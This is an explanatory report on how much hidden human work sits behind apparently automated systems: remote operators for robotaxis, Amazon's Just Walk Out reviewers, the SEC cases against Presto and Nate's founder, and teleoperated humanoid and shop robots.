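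The Houston crash injured nobody and did only minor damage. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, both Austin crashes happened with a safety monitor and no passengers in the car. Tesla kept its crash descriptions confidential until May 2026. Its March letter to Markey also did not address his question about crashes in which remote assistance played a part, although two of the three crashes had already happened.

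Crash reports leave out remote interventions that ended safely, so Electrek's observation that every reported intervention ended in a collision doesn't show how often they fail. Three crashes would be a very bad record for 30 takeovers but a good one for 30,000, given that the cars were already in awkward places. Electrek acknowledges that nobody can calculate the rate, because Tesla doesn't disclose the number of takeovers.

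Electrek cites a tracking site's count of roughly 26 active Tesla cars across Austin, Dallas and Houston. If the fleet had been that size throughout the first year, 30,000 takeovers would mean about three per car every day, which does not fit Tesla's description of takeovers as rare. The true number is probably much lower and the crash rate per takeover correspondingly higher, but calculating the difference would require Tesla's logs. The school bus case has the same selection problem, since the NTSB does not investigate the mornings when a Waymo agent answers correctly.

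In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, claimed that the company's robotaxis were driving in Austin with no safety monitor inside. Futurism cites an earlier Electrek report that Tesla appeared to have put employees in cars that followed the robotaxis for the whole trip. If so, each of those trips still used at least one human driver.

### Ratios from China

Chinese robotaxi companies are less secretive about their ratios of vehicles to remote operators, at least with investors. The Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen (2026), drawing on *The AV Market Strategist*'s notes, reported that WeRide told investors it had 40 vehicles per operator in 2025, up from ten a year earlier. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide still had three vehicles per operator. Pony.ai had 20 vehicles per operator.

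For years before these numbers, Chinese regulators required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, according to the newsletter's commentary. It attributes the rule to concern about road safety and the jobs of millions of taxi drivers. The authorities have since loosened the rule.

| Operation | Vehicles per operator | Operators per 1,000 vehicles | Date | Where the figure comes from |
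|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's earlier rule | about 3 | about 333 | Before the rules loosened | Newsletter, in Human Progress |
| WeRide | 10 | 100 | A year before the 2025 figure | Company claim, in Elektroniktidningen |
| WeRide | 40 | 25 | 2025 | Company claim, in Elektroniktidningen |
| WeRide, Saudi Arabia | 3 | 333 | Early 2026 | Elektroniktidningen |
| Pony.ai | 20 | 50 | Early 2025 | Company claim, in Human Progress |
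| Waymo | 43 | 23 | February 2026 | Newsletter's division of company figures |

The table does not rank the companies by ability. Waymo's ratio of 43 counts its entire fleet, and WeRide's 40 may or may not do the same. Waymo's agents wait for requests from any car, while the Swedish magazine Elektroniktidningen describes WeRide's operators as each monitoring several vehicles, which is more demanding work if that description is accurate. The magazine also warns that the two companies drive in different places and that their services must differ in countless details. None of the companies has had its ratio independently checked in public, and all of them benefit from a high one because fewer operators per car means lower running costs, and nobody has yet made robotaxis profitable.

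The trend is more informative than the ranking, but it has several possible causes. WeRide could have gone from ten to 40 vehicles per operator because its cars ask for help less often, because regulators stopped requiring so many people, or because each operator now works harder. The Saudi figure shows that one company with one kind of software can need, or be required to have, 13 times as many operators in a different country. Progress has also been uneven. Pony.ai announced 20 vehicles per operator in its results for early 2025 and aimed for 30 by the end of that year, yet Elektroniktidningen still reported 20 in 2026.

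Each further increase in the number of vehicles per operator also saves fewer people. Going from three vehicles per operator to ten removes 233 operators per 1,000 vehicles. Going from ten to 40 removes another 75, and doubling the ratio to 80 would remove only 12 or 13 more. At that stage a company has little to gain from cutting operators further, and it needs spare people for times when many cars need help at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco. When its assistants are too busy, Zoox calls in more of them, moves sessions to another centre, or reduces the number of robotaxis available, according to its letter to Markey.

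### Everyone else who keeps the cars running

Waymo has many cars for each remote operator, but it told Markey that operators are only a small part of its workforce, to show how many jobs it creates in the cities where it operates. The other workers include test drivers, mechanics, electricians who build and maintain the chargers, construction workers, people who prepare the cars for passengers, security guards and facilities managers. Waymo cites thousands of jobs across the country and hundreds in the cities it serves but gives no exact total, so outsiders can't calculate how many cars it has for each member of its total support staff.

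Some of this work exists because there is no driver. When a passenger is sick in a robotaxi, an agent has to check the cabin and a depot worker has to clean it, whereas a taxi driver would do both. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a Waymo depot worker who had found human faeces on the back seat and did not consider it the nastiest find.

Remote help and work on the ground can also replace each other. If a Motional assistant can't solve a problem, the car stays where it has safely stopped and the company may send somebody out to it. Tesla's operators drive stranded cars away remotely, partly to avoid sending somebody. A company that forbids remote driving may therefore need more people on the ground, but its ratio of cars to remote operators doesn't include them. If Waymo had as many workers per car as the New York Times reported for Cruise, its February fleet would have needed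 4,500 people, and about one in 13 of them would be remote agents.

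## How much of Amazon's Just Walk Out checkout was done by people?

The staff behind Just Walk Out, Amazon's system for shops without tills, worked mostly from recordings. They checked or corrected the software's conclusions afterwards, whereas robotaxi assistants have to answer while a car waits in the road. In 2024 Amazon declined to say what share of purchases the staff checked. The best-known figure, about 700 reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022, comes from a press report, and one of the system's inventors thinks it sounds high. The claim that workers in India watched shoppers live seems to be a distortion of that report.

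### How the system builds a receipt

Amazon opened the first shop with the technology in 2018, in the lobby of a Seattle building. A shopper identifies herself at the entrance with an app, a bank card or a palm scan. Amazon (2024) explains in a blog post that the software links her payment method to a temporary code, which it keeps until she leaves. Cameras film the shelves, and weight sensors register when products are taken or put back. When the software detects a hand on a product, it identifies the product and the shopper, then adds the item to her virtual basket. It charges her after she leaves.

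The software may struggle when two people reach for the same shelf at once, or when somebody puts a yoghurt back among the cheeses. A weight sensor can show that the shelf is 150 grams lighter, but the software needs the video to decide who took the item.

Amazon's staff label recorded clips to show who took what, which trains the software, and they also check purchases. Dilip Kumar, an Amazon vice-president who helped invent the system, described these checks in an interview with Fortune (Del Rey, 2024, *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*). The software assigns a confidence level to each event, and a person may verify what happened if that level falls below a threshold. Staff also examine a sample of visits that came close to the threshold to find out why confidence wasn't higher, and check some receipts for accuracy because the system can't audit itself.

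Amazon chooses the threshold. If it wants fewer wrong bills, it can raise the threshold and send more visits to people, even though the software is no worse. The number of reviews therefore depends on how cautious the company is as well as how good the software is, as the number of help requests did at Cruise.

### What "700 per 1,000" counted

In May 2023, the technology news site The Information reported in *How Amazon's Big Bet on 'Just Walk Out' Stumbled* that over 1,000 workers in India were helping to run Just Walk Out in mid-2022. Their work included labelling images and video and double-checking some transactions. Amazon disputed the number of workers but acknowledged that they did both kinds of work.

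*Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* (2024) relays the other figure, that the system required about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, 14 to 35 times Amazon's target of 20 to 50. The article appeared in a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board. Amazon said the share of sales needing review had since fallen.

Other retellings changed the figure from reviews per 1,000 sales to a share of sales. USA Today, relying on Business Insider's summary, wrote that staff had to review about 700 of every 1,000 sales, and Gizmodo reported this as 70% of sales. But a single complicated shopping trip might need several reviews, so 700 reviews could cover 700 sales once each or 350 sales twice. "Reviews per 1,000 sales" is probably closer to The Information's wording, because the retelling that uses it also keeps both ends of the target range, while USA Today gives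 only the figure of 50. If so, 70% is the highest share of sales the figure allows, and the true share could have been well below it.

When Fortune asked Kumar about the 700, he said that staff had tagged a "significant portion" of early transactions in the large shops to train the software, and that this work was separate from the receipts. He denied that people had reviewed 700 of every 1,000 receipts, suggested that the figure combined different kinds of work, and said he did not know the actual total.

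If most of the 700 reviews were checks on doubtful purchases, people were doing a large part of the checkout, but if most were for training, the shops could have billed their customers without them, perhaps with more mistakes. Amazon would have wanted to reduce both kinds of work, so the target doesn't show which was more common. The newsletter's word "required" suggests that the reviews were checks the system needed. Kumar's account suggests that they were for training, but he had an interest in making the system look more automatic.

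### How double-checking became live watching

The 2023 story attracted little attention until April 2024, when Amazon said it was removing Just Walk Out from the 28 Amazon Fresh supermarkets and two Whole Foods shops in the United States that used it. Articles about the removal repeated the figures from India. The Pixel Envy blog post *Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Technology Is an Illusion* quotes Gizmodo's version: "The cashiers were simply moved off-site, and they watched you as you shopped."

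*Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV* (Wooden, 2024) reports that within about two weeks the claim had become that the system relied on over 1,000 people watching shoppers walk around. Wooden thought it more likely that people were reviewing video afterwards to get the bills right.

Amazon told USA Today that it was "misleading and inaccurate" to say the technology relied on people watching shoppers live from India, but acknowledged in the same statement that staff validated "a small portion of shopping visits" from recorded clips. According to another statement, in Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon’s checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review*, these could be visits where the software could not determine with complete confidence what a shopper had bought.

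Amazon consistently denied, including in its blog post, that staff watched live video to generate receipts, but it was less consistent about whether they checked purchases. The post described their job as labelling data and did not mention the checks, so someone who read only the post could conclude that no person ever looked at a customer's bill. Kumar told Fortune that people did review a "very small percentage" of videos as part of producing receipts, but he would not give the percentage.

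The Information's reporter Theo Wayt also complained about the coverage in an April 2024 column, calling the episode a telling example of how online media spread and distort information. He thought people had ignored the story in 2023 because new chatbots still amazed them, and noticed it in 2024 because pundits were now looking for AI products to attack. He also observed that technology companies had happily encouraged the excitement. In a September 2023 press release, an Amazon executive had compared the technology behind Just Walk Out to "magic".

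The delay in sending receipts is also some evidence against live watching. Receipts arrived between a few minutes and some hours after a shopper left, according to Fortune (2024), but someone watching live would have known what the shopper had taken by the time she reached the door. The delay fits better with people reviewing a queue of recorded clips, though slow computing could also explain it. Amazon was promising that new algorithms and more computing inside the shops would make receipts faster.

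Amazon admits that people in India labelled video and checked some purchases. The claim that they were cashiers who watched customers live is not supported by the report behind it, which described labelling and double-checking. Nobody outside Amazon can verify the figures of 1,000 workers and 700 reviews, or Amazon's "small portion", which could mean 2% of visits or 20%.

### Why Amazon took it out of its supermarkets

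Kumar told Fortune that Amazon removed the system because people doing a large weekly shop want to see a running total and know whether their coupons have worked. With Just Walk Out, they could see neither until the receipt came. Amazon replaced it with the Dash Cart, a trolley with a scanner and a screen. Trolleys also cost less, because a shop needs only enough for its customers, rather than cameras and sensors across its whole floor. Many readers had instead taken the removal as proof that the software had never worked.

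Human work may still have played a part. An Amazon spokesman told Fortune that the supermarkets were changing their layouts and product ranges, which would have required significant retraining of Just Walk Out. Staff label video to train the software, so a shop that keeps moving its shelves probably needs people to keep labelling. A small kiosk with a fixed range of drinks and snacks would need less labelling.

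In April 2024, more than 140 shops owned by other companies used Just Walk Out, including shops in stadiums, airports and hospitals, and Amazon planned to more than double that number within the year. In January 2026, Amazon announced that it would close its own Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops and convert some of them to Whole Foods, while continuing to offer Just Walk Out to other retailers.

### Why these figures give no ratio of workers to shops

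Dividing the 1,000 workers by the number of shops doesn't give a reliable figure for how many people each shop needed. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter counted 47 Fresh shops with Just Walk Out in the United States and Britain, which would mean about 21 workers per shop, but the workforce figure is from 2022 and the shop count is from 2024. The count also leaves out the Amazon Go shops and those of other retailers. The 1,000 appears to be everyone employed, of whom only some would be on duty at a given moment, and the split between labelling and checking is unknown. Labelled video from one shop can also improve the software in all the others, so the labellers' work can't be assigned to a single shop.

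The time reviewers spent per sale would be more informative than the number of reviews, but Amazon has not published how long a review takes. If it takes two minutes, which is a guess, then at the 2022 rate of 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, reviewers would have spent an average of 84 seconds per sale. A cashier may need about that long to scan a sandwich and a drink and take payment, so the system would have saved money mainly by paying lower wages in India. At the target rate of 50 reviews per 1,000 sales, reviewers would have spent six seconds per sale, and the system would have saved nearly all the labour at the till.

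However many purchases need review, a shop needs fewer people than a robotaxi company would for the same amount of work, because receipts can be sent later. If a busy lunch hour produces 600 doubtful purchases and each takes two minutes to review, that is 20 hours of work. Twenty people could finish it within the hour, but five are enough if receipts can arrive up to four hours later. They can review the clips in any order, and if they find an error after a shopper has paid, Amazon can refund her.

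A car stopped in traffic cannot wait even four minutes for help without causing trouble, and a refund cannot undo a collision. Cruise therefore had to keep enough assistants free to answer almost at once, even though many of them were idle at quiet times. Companies that help moving machines have to staff for their busiest hour rather than for the average hour, which is enough for reviewing recordings.

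### Presto and its 95%

Amazon mostly avoided giving numbers. Presto Automation, a Californian company that sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants, gave investors precise figures that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found misleading.

*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, an SEC order of 14 January 2025, describes how Presto Voice worked. Presto first ran the product on technology from another company, Hi Auto, but described the technology as its own. In September 2022 it began installing a version built on its own speech recognition. This software turned a customer's words into text, which a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read and entered as an order. The system then converted the confirmation into speech for the customer. Every order needed a worker, and the customer waited in her car until the worker had finished. Yet in five filings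 between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that the product eliminated "human order taking".

Presto also reported a "non-intervention" rate that counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff, so a worker abroad could enter an entire order without lowering it. Investors naturally took the rate to mean the share of orders that no person had touched.

| Share of orders | What it counts |
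|---|---|
| Over 95% | Orders without help from restaurant staff, as Presto reported to investors in January 2023 |
| 85% on average | The same measure across restaurants using Presto's own technology, as Presto disclosed in December 2023 |
| About 30% | Orders that no remote worker entered, in an advanced version on trial from June 2023 |
| None | Orders that no remote worker entered, in the original version |

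In January 2023 a Presto executive warned that the company was advertising its accuracy to investors without disclosing that the AI was "doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its filings between October and December 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation. An analyst who covered the company's shares told the SEC that they had not known until then how much people were involved.

The SEC found that Presto had broken a rule against obtaining money through untrue or misleading statements, which a company can break through negligence alone. Presto had no proper process for checking its filings and had not made anyone formally responsible for their accuracy. It settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC ordered it not to commit further violations. The SEC took Presto's finances into account and imposed no civil penalty, according to The D&O Diary, a blog on the liability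 of company directors. By then Presto had sold its assets to investors led by Remus Capital. The business continued as Presto Phoenix, according to *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025).

### Nate's purchasing assistants

The allegations against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, are more serious. Nate promised to complete a purchase on any retailer's website after a single tap. In an April 2025 civil complaint, the SEC (2025) alleges that Saniger raised over $42 million by claiming that AI completed the purchases, although contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were filling in the forms.

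In February 2020, an investor asked Saniger how often a person had to get involved. He replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the most important sites. According to the complaint, workers were then completing virtually every order by hand. In June 2021, an employee messaged him that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That autumn, Nate began using bots for a significant share of orders, but they were simple ones that worked only on particular websites, a technology Saniger had disparaged to investors.

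An investor who bought something through Nate's app could see that the purchase had worked, but not whether software or a person had made it. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through, and that he gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those people's later orders promptly.

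In a parallel criminal case, federal prosecutors charged Saniger with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each carrying up to 20 years in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025) describes hundreds of "purchasing assistants" in a Philippine call centre. It alleges that Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard showing the automation rate and told people that the data was a trade secret. CBS News, citing the indictment, reports that Nate set up a new call centre when a tropical storm hit the Philippines in October 2021, which suggests that the app depended on the workers there.

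An article in The Information cast doubt on Nate's technology in June 2022. Nate failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023. Its investors lost tens of millions of dollars, according to the SEC. Unlike the order against Presto, the complaint and the indictment contain only allegations. No court had tested them when the authorities announced the charges, and Saniger is presumed innocent unless proven guilty.

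### When hidden help becomes fraud

The SEC objects to what Presto told investors about its workers, and the charges against Saniger also concern investors. The authorities do not treat the use of hidden workers as an offence in itself in either case. Such cases require them to show that a statement was false or misleading, that it would have mattered to a reasonable investor, and that there was some degree of fault. Carelessness was enough for Presto, but the SEC's main fraud claim against Saniger requires that he knew the truth or recklessly disregarded it. Customers who thought software was taking their order gained nothing directly from either case. Other laws protect deceived consumers, but the authorities did not use them here.

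The legal risk therefore depends less on how much work people do than on what the company says about it. If Presto had told investors from the start that people entered every order, the SEC would have had no complaint about its human order-takers, though the product would have looked far less valuable. Amazon's word "magic" is too vague to prove false. Its phrase "small portion" makes a factual claim, but one that is hard to disprove without agreement on what counts as small.

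This gives companies a reason to say as little as possible, because a firm that withholds its rate of human help can't mislead anyone with a flattering definition of "intervention". All seven robotaxi firms that Senator Markey asked for their rates withheld them. Waymo called its rate a trade secret, as Saniger allegedly called Nate's. Outsiders can't tell from that label whether a rate is valuable or embarrassing, so it isn't evidence that Waymo's rate is bad.

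## Were humanoid robots in public demonstrations controlled by people?

People controlled at least some of them. Insiders said that Tesla employees remotely controlled some of what the company's Optimus robots did at an event in October 2024. A year later, when a reporter tried 1X's home robot, NEO, a person in a headset controlled it for every task. 1X had told customers about its operators, but Tesla's chief executive did not mention any in his presentation. Figure, another American maker, states that its robots act on their own and has published a success rate, but it ran the test itself. Many popular robot videos come with no statement about whether a person controlled the robot.

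### How a person drives a humanoid

An operator must see what the robot sees, and a computer must measure how the operator moves. NEO's operators hold controllers and wear a virtual-reality headset that shows pictures from two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. The Chinese company Unitree measures more of the body. UA.News' *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian* describes straps with sensors on the operator's arms, legs and torso, and touch-sensitive gloves that capture finger movements. Tesla has put workers in motion-capture suits, which serve much the same purpose as the straps.

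Software then works out which joint angles would give the robot a similar pose. It can't copy the operator's angles because the robot's limbs have different lengths and its joints have different limits. The motors move the robot into that pose, and the operator watches and corrects it. Unitree claims a delay of 80 to 100 milliseconds between the person's movement and the robot's. If the operator's hand moves at two metres a second, the robot's hand is 16 to 20 centimetres behind. That gap hardly matters when the robot is waving, but it would matter if the robot were catching a falling glass. A long-distance connection would add to the delay.

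The operator usually leaves balance to the robot. A person wearing a headset can't feel a distant robot start to tip, and the robot's weight is distributed differently from a person's, so it would soon fall if its legs copied the operator's exactly. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes how the company trained software for this. Its lowest layer of control learned entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments with varied conditions, before Figure used it on real robots. Similar software can keep a robot upright whether a person or a program is moving its arms. A humanoid in a demonstration may therefore be walking by itself while a person controls its hands.

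*Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), a blog post that draws on an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki, distinguishes pre-programmed, autonomous and teleoperated robots. Robots operated with handheld controllers belong in a separate category, because the person gives orders without making the movements.

| Type of control | What a person does during the performance | What the software does |
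|---|---|---|
| Full teleoperation | Makes the movements that the robot copies | Fits them to the robot's body and usually keeps it balanced |
| Handheld commands | Steers, or presses a button to start a wave or a kick | Performs a routine it learned beforehand |
| Scripted motion | Starts the sequence, at most | Plays back a fixed series of movements |
| Autonomous action | Sets a goal, at most | Chooses movements according to what the sensors detect |

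People used handheld controllers to run Chinese humanoids at the IFA electronics fair in Berlin in September 2026. A visitor who noticed a controller could conclude that someone was deciding when the robot walked or waved, but not that the person was moving its limbs. A robot that moves its own limbs on command can do more by itself than one that copies a person in a suit, but it still occupies one person for as long as someone has to choose its next action.

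### Optimus in Burbank and Miami

Tesla showed its Optimus humanoid robots to outsiders at its "We, Robot" event in Burbank, California, on 10 October 2024. The robots walked among investors, analysts and fans, talked, poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors. Electrek (2024) reported the next day that the robots seemed to be under human control, and found their conversation impressively realistic.

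*Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times, cited people familiar with the matter who said that employees elsewhere had overseen many of the robots' interactions with guests, while the robots walked without outside control. One of these people said the robots needed this help because Musk had asked for them only about three weeks beforehand, which left no time to get the software ready.

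Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and Tesla did not immediately reply, but the account fits the other evidence. A video that appears to come from the event shows an Optimus bartender acknowledging that it was "assisted by a human". People therefore very likely operated some of the robots. It is less clear how much they did, because "many" interactions does not give a proportion, and nobody has published the number of operators or established whether they supplied the voices.

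Some guests heard the bartender's admission in person, and other people later saw it on video. Musk did not mention operators on the webcast, where he told viewers that Optimus would walk dogs, mow lawns and babysit. The fund manager Gene Munster said he had been "fooled", though he still thought the event gave a glimpse of the robot's potential. Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, believed that the robots had relied on human intervention and did not show "significant progress", according to Xataka On. Whether the robots can act autonomously matters to investors because Musk has projected that Optimus could eventually make up as much as 80% of Tesla's value.

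Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* that Musk did address the question a year later, in October 2025, when he described a video of Optimus practising martial arts as "AI, not tele-operated". He also told investors that nobody had been controlling the robot that did kung fu beside the actor Jared Leto at a film premiere. Both statements may be true, but a robot that performs a learned routine after somebody presses a button is also using AI without teleoperation, and it need not understand anything about its opponent. A sparring partner who made moves that Tesla hadn't rehearsed would be a better test.

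In early December 2025, an Optimus robot was handing out water bottles at a Tesla event in Miami called "Autonomy Visualized". It knocked some bottles off the table, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. A video on Reddit led people to speculate that an operator had taken off a headset and the robot had copied the gesture. Tesla did not immediately respond to Quiroz-Gutierrez, who treats the cause as unknown.

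The gesture suggests that a person was controlling the robot, and what happened in Burbank makes that more plausible. At least one other explanation is that the robot learned the gesture in training. Tesla has trained its robots on the movements of workers in headsets, and if a recording continued until the worker took the headset off, a robot trained on it might reproduce the gesture by itself. An operator still seems more likely, but the video isn't enough to confirm it. Tesla's records from that day probably would show which explanation is right. The fall is much weaker evidence than Bloomberg's report, which drew on sources inside the operation.

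### NEO and its announced operators

The American company 1X opened orders for its humanoid robot NEO in late October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month with a six-month commitment. Fortune (2025) noted that NEO performed none of its tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) quotes the operator telling the reporter, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building."

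SMARTmania reports on what appears to be the same trial, in which NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and nearly fell while closing the dishwasher. A person was making the decisions throughout, so the slowness must have come from the robot's body, its cameras or the controls. Better software for choosing actions may not remove those limits.

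1X had not hidden any of this. The video reviewer Marques Brownlee, responding to the Journal's test, said that the company had labelled the two scenes in which NEO acted alone, getting the door and putting away dishes. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, replied that everything presented as AI was "100% autonomous" and that he hoped to ship a "mostly fully autonomous" robot in 2026. The company's statements are the only evidence that NEO acted alone in those two scenes.

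1X promises early owners of NEO "basic autonomy" that will grow over time. Owners can book a session with a 1X "Expert" for chores that NEO hasn't learned. The company's order page describes the Expert as supervising, but an employee in a headset who moves the robot's arms is teleoperating it. OODA Loop reported in 2026 that 1X had not specified which functions would work without people at launch. According to Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*, Børnich conceded in a podcast interview that a customer who wants everything to work perfectly from the first day will need some teleoperation.

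According to SMARTmania's description of the sessions, the Experts are 1X employees in the United States. An owner schedules a session and then lets the Expert in by voice or phone. Rings of light on the sides of the robot's head change colour while a person is connected. This is better disclosure than a page on a website, because it shows everyone in the house when an operator is present. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, but the Expert can still see things like letters on the kitchen table. Owners can also mark rooms as forbidden, though NEO then can't clean them.

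Each session needs one operator for one robot, but the sessions are by appointment. If every owner booked one hour a week, an Expert who spent 34 hours a week in sessions could serve 34 homes. Amazon's reviewers also had some flexibility about when they worked, because receipts did not have to be sent immediately. Operators could not schedule their help in this way for a robot that needed rescuing whenever it got stuck.

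### Labels, and the robots said to act alone

Token Runner examined ten videos from six makers on 28 October 2026. Figure stated in three videos that the robot was autonomous, and AGIBOT partly labelled one. Boston Dynamics, in three videos, and Unitree and UBTECH, in one each, did not say whether the robot was autonomous. The site did not check the tenth video, from 1X, because it had no captions.

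Unitree labeled a September 2026 post "Fully Autonomous" but put no such label on the launch of its H2-X robot, which had 14.7 million impressions on X. A missing label is not evidence that a person was controlling the robot, and Token Runner could not confirm whether anyone had teleoperated the H2-X. A label is also not proof of autonomy by itself, because the maker writes it.

DonanımHaber's *Robotları Kontrol Eden İnsan Operatörler Gizleniyor!* reports that hidden operators are common across the industry, citing what it describes as an MIT report. The Turkish summary includes no count of demonstrations or explanation of how anyone checked them, so it is a reason for general suspicion but weak evidence about any one robot.

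In its best-documented demonstration, Unitree disclosed that people were controlling the robots. On 27 November 2026, it released a video of humanoids copying people's punches, runs and finger movements in real time. One robot sparred with a person in an inflatable bear suit, and another followed its operator through a somersault and landed on its feet. Software presumably had to correct that landing, because the robot's body differs from the operator's and it lands slightly later.

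Unitree advertised the system with a synchronisation rate of up to 99.8% and a delay as low as 80 milliseconds, but the two figures come from different modes. Unitree claims a rate of 99.8% with a delay of about 100 milliseconds in standard mode, and a rate of 99.5% with a delay of 80 milliseconds in the faster mode. It has not disclosed how it calculates the rate, so outsiders can't tell what goes wrong in the remaining fraction of a percent. The rate measures how well a robot copies a person and doesn't show how well it would operate alone.

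Figure makes the most detailed claim of autonomy. In the first version of its Helix software, one neural network used camera images and joint positions to control the upper body, and could adjust its movements 200 times a second. In Helix 02, the network controls the whole robot, including the legs and individual fingers, and also uses palm cameras and fingertip touch sensors. These details explain how a robot could work without an operator, but they don't establish that none was connected in a particular video.

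Figure's September 2026 test is better evidence. Token Runner reports that the company tried its Helix 2.5 software in 30 homes that were new to the robots. For each task, Figure used the same trained version in every home, and it counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The robots succeeded 56% of the time when Figure had first trained the software on video of people, and 9% when it had not.

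That rule about failures avoids the trick in Presto's "non-intervention" rate, which left out the people doing most of the work. A result of 56% is also modest enough to be believable, and Figure cautioned that it had not solved general humanoid robotics. But the company chose the tasks and scored the attempts. The result would be more convincing if an outsider chose the chores and, if the software can run on board, switched off the robot's wireless link first. The Journal's trial of NEO was independent, and the robot turned out to have an operator, as its maker had said it might.

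### How operators train their replacements

Teleoperation also produces training data. While a person drives a robot, a computer can record the robot's camera images and the person's commands. Engineers then train a neural network to predict the commands from the images. If its predictions are accurate enough, the network can control the robot, and an operator is needed only when it fails.

Børnich describes a "data pyramid" with a small amount of teleoperation data at the top, above general internet video and video of people doing chores. When NEO's software can't finish a task, an operator takes over, and the recording is especially useful for training because it shows how to handle a situation the network got wrong. A company that uses many operators today may therefore need fewer later. Employing a skilled operator for every robot is expensive, so the company has a strong financial reason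 to use fewer.

Telexistence, a Tokyo company that puts robots in convenience stores, is trying this. Its robots already restock most drinks automatically, and remote operators handle mishaps such as a bottle that has rolled over inside the shelf. Telexistence is giving its recordings to Physical Intelligence, an American developer of robot software, so that the robots can learn to handle these mishaps too. Physical Intelligence quotes a maker of packaging robots that reports considerable improvements in autonomous performance at its customers' sites, but the maker is a Physical Intelligence partner.

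The measured results are much less impressive so far. Telexistence and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, tested a large NVIDIA model called DreamZero on Telexistence's two-armed robot, which had to pick up a block of a given colour. AWS's *Bringing a Frontier World Model to the Convenience Store* reports that the best version trained on simulated data succeeded in 45% of attempts in simulation, and another succeeded in 35%. A version trained on recordings of the real robot succeeded in none.

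The zero is partly an artefact of the test, because the engineers ran that version in a simulator whose joints did not match the real robot's, and their recordings covered only the right arm. The experiment shows how hard it is to move between simulation and reality, but not how well a real robot would do after training on real recordings. For a supermarket-style task, picking up a bottle at the till, the team measured only how closely the software's predicted movements matched an operator's. AWS warns that a model can match an operator's movements closely and still fail at the task.

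Bad recordings are another obstacle. Reviewers judged 91 of 183 recordings of the block task faulty, for reasons such as the robot standing idle, the robot taking the wrong block, or a human hand coming into view. An hour of teleoperation therefore yields less than an hour of useful data. Such faults also make it a little more plausible that a stray headset gesture remained in Optimus's training data.

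Teleoperation may not turn out to be the main source of progress. The large gain in Figure's home test came from video of people, filmed without a robot or operator. Figure's *Project Go-Big* claims that the company's robots learned to navigate cluttered rooms from such video alone. Børnich still expects people to use teleoperation after robots become fully autonomous. He uses a NEO to attend meetings at his company when he is travelling, and thinks engineers could repair things at remote sites the same way.

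### Fifty shop robots per worker

A fully teleoperated robot needs at least one operator for as long as it is working. That saves no labour by itself, though it can move the work to a country with lower wages. Telexistence needs far fewer operators per robot because its staff step in only when something goes wrong. Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore* reports that workers at Astro Robotics in Manila each look after up to 50 robots in Japanese shops, and that the robots falter about 4% of the time. Holistic News also gives the figure of 50, but both took it from the news site Rest of World, so they count as one source.

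The other published numbers suggest that 50 is the maximum load, not the usual one. According to an extract from the same article on HumanProgress, around 60 people in Manila monitor robots in over 300 shops, day and night. The extract doesn't specify whether the 60 are the whole staff or one shift. The table assumes one robot per shop and five employees for each desk staffed around the clock.

| Assumption | Operators on duty | Robots per operator on duty |
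|---|---|---|
| Each operator watches 50 | 6 | 50 |
| The 60 are the whole staff | 12 | 25 |
| The 60 are all on duty at once | 60 | 5 |

The 4% figure supports the same conclusion. If it means 4% of the time, one operator can handle at most 25 robots, the same limit as for Cruise's cars at that percentage. One operator could handle 50 if the 4% refers to attempts at placing a drink and recoveries are quick, or if the robots stand idle for much of the day. Some of the 60 may also have other duties, such as recording training data. An average of about 25 robots per operator fits the evidence best, but Astro Robotics would have to publish its shift rota to confirm it.

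Even 25 is far more than anyone could manage with humanoids today, mainly because restocking drinks is a much simpler job. The restocking machine is an arm that runs on a track behind the shelves. It has no legs and can't fall over. NVIDIA, whose technology it uses, says cameras scan each shelf and the software identifies which drinks are running low and plans how to restock them. The products are rigid and familiar, the shelves don't move, and customers are on the other side. If a can drops, leaving it there for ten minutes does little harm. Oitzman describes how an operator puts on a headset and picks it up with the robot's arm, without involving the shop's staff.

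The operators' recordings have not obviously reduced the need for operators. In 2022 NVIDIA reported that the robots restocked drinks automatically more than 98% of the time, while the later figure of 4% for human help implies 96%. The two figures may count different things, and the robots may since have moved into more awkward shops, so the difference doesn't show that they got worse. But three years of data from hundreds of shops produced no visible fall in the published rate of help. Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) reported that Astro Robotics had more than 30 people controlling robots in December 2023. By 2025 it had about twice as many.

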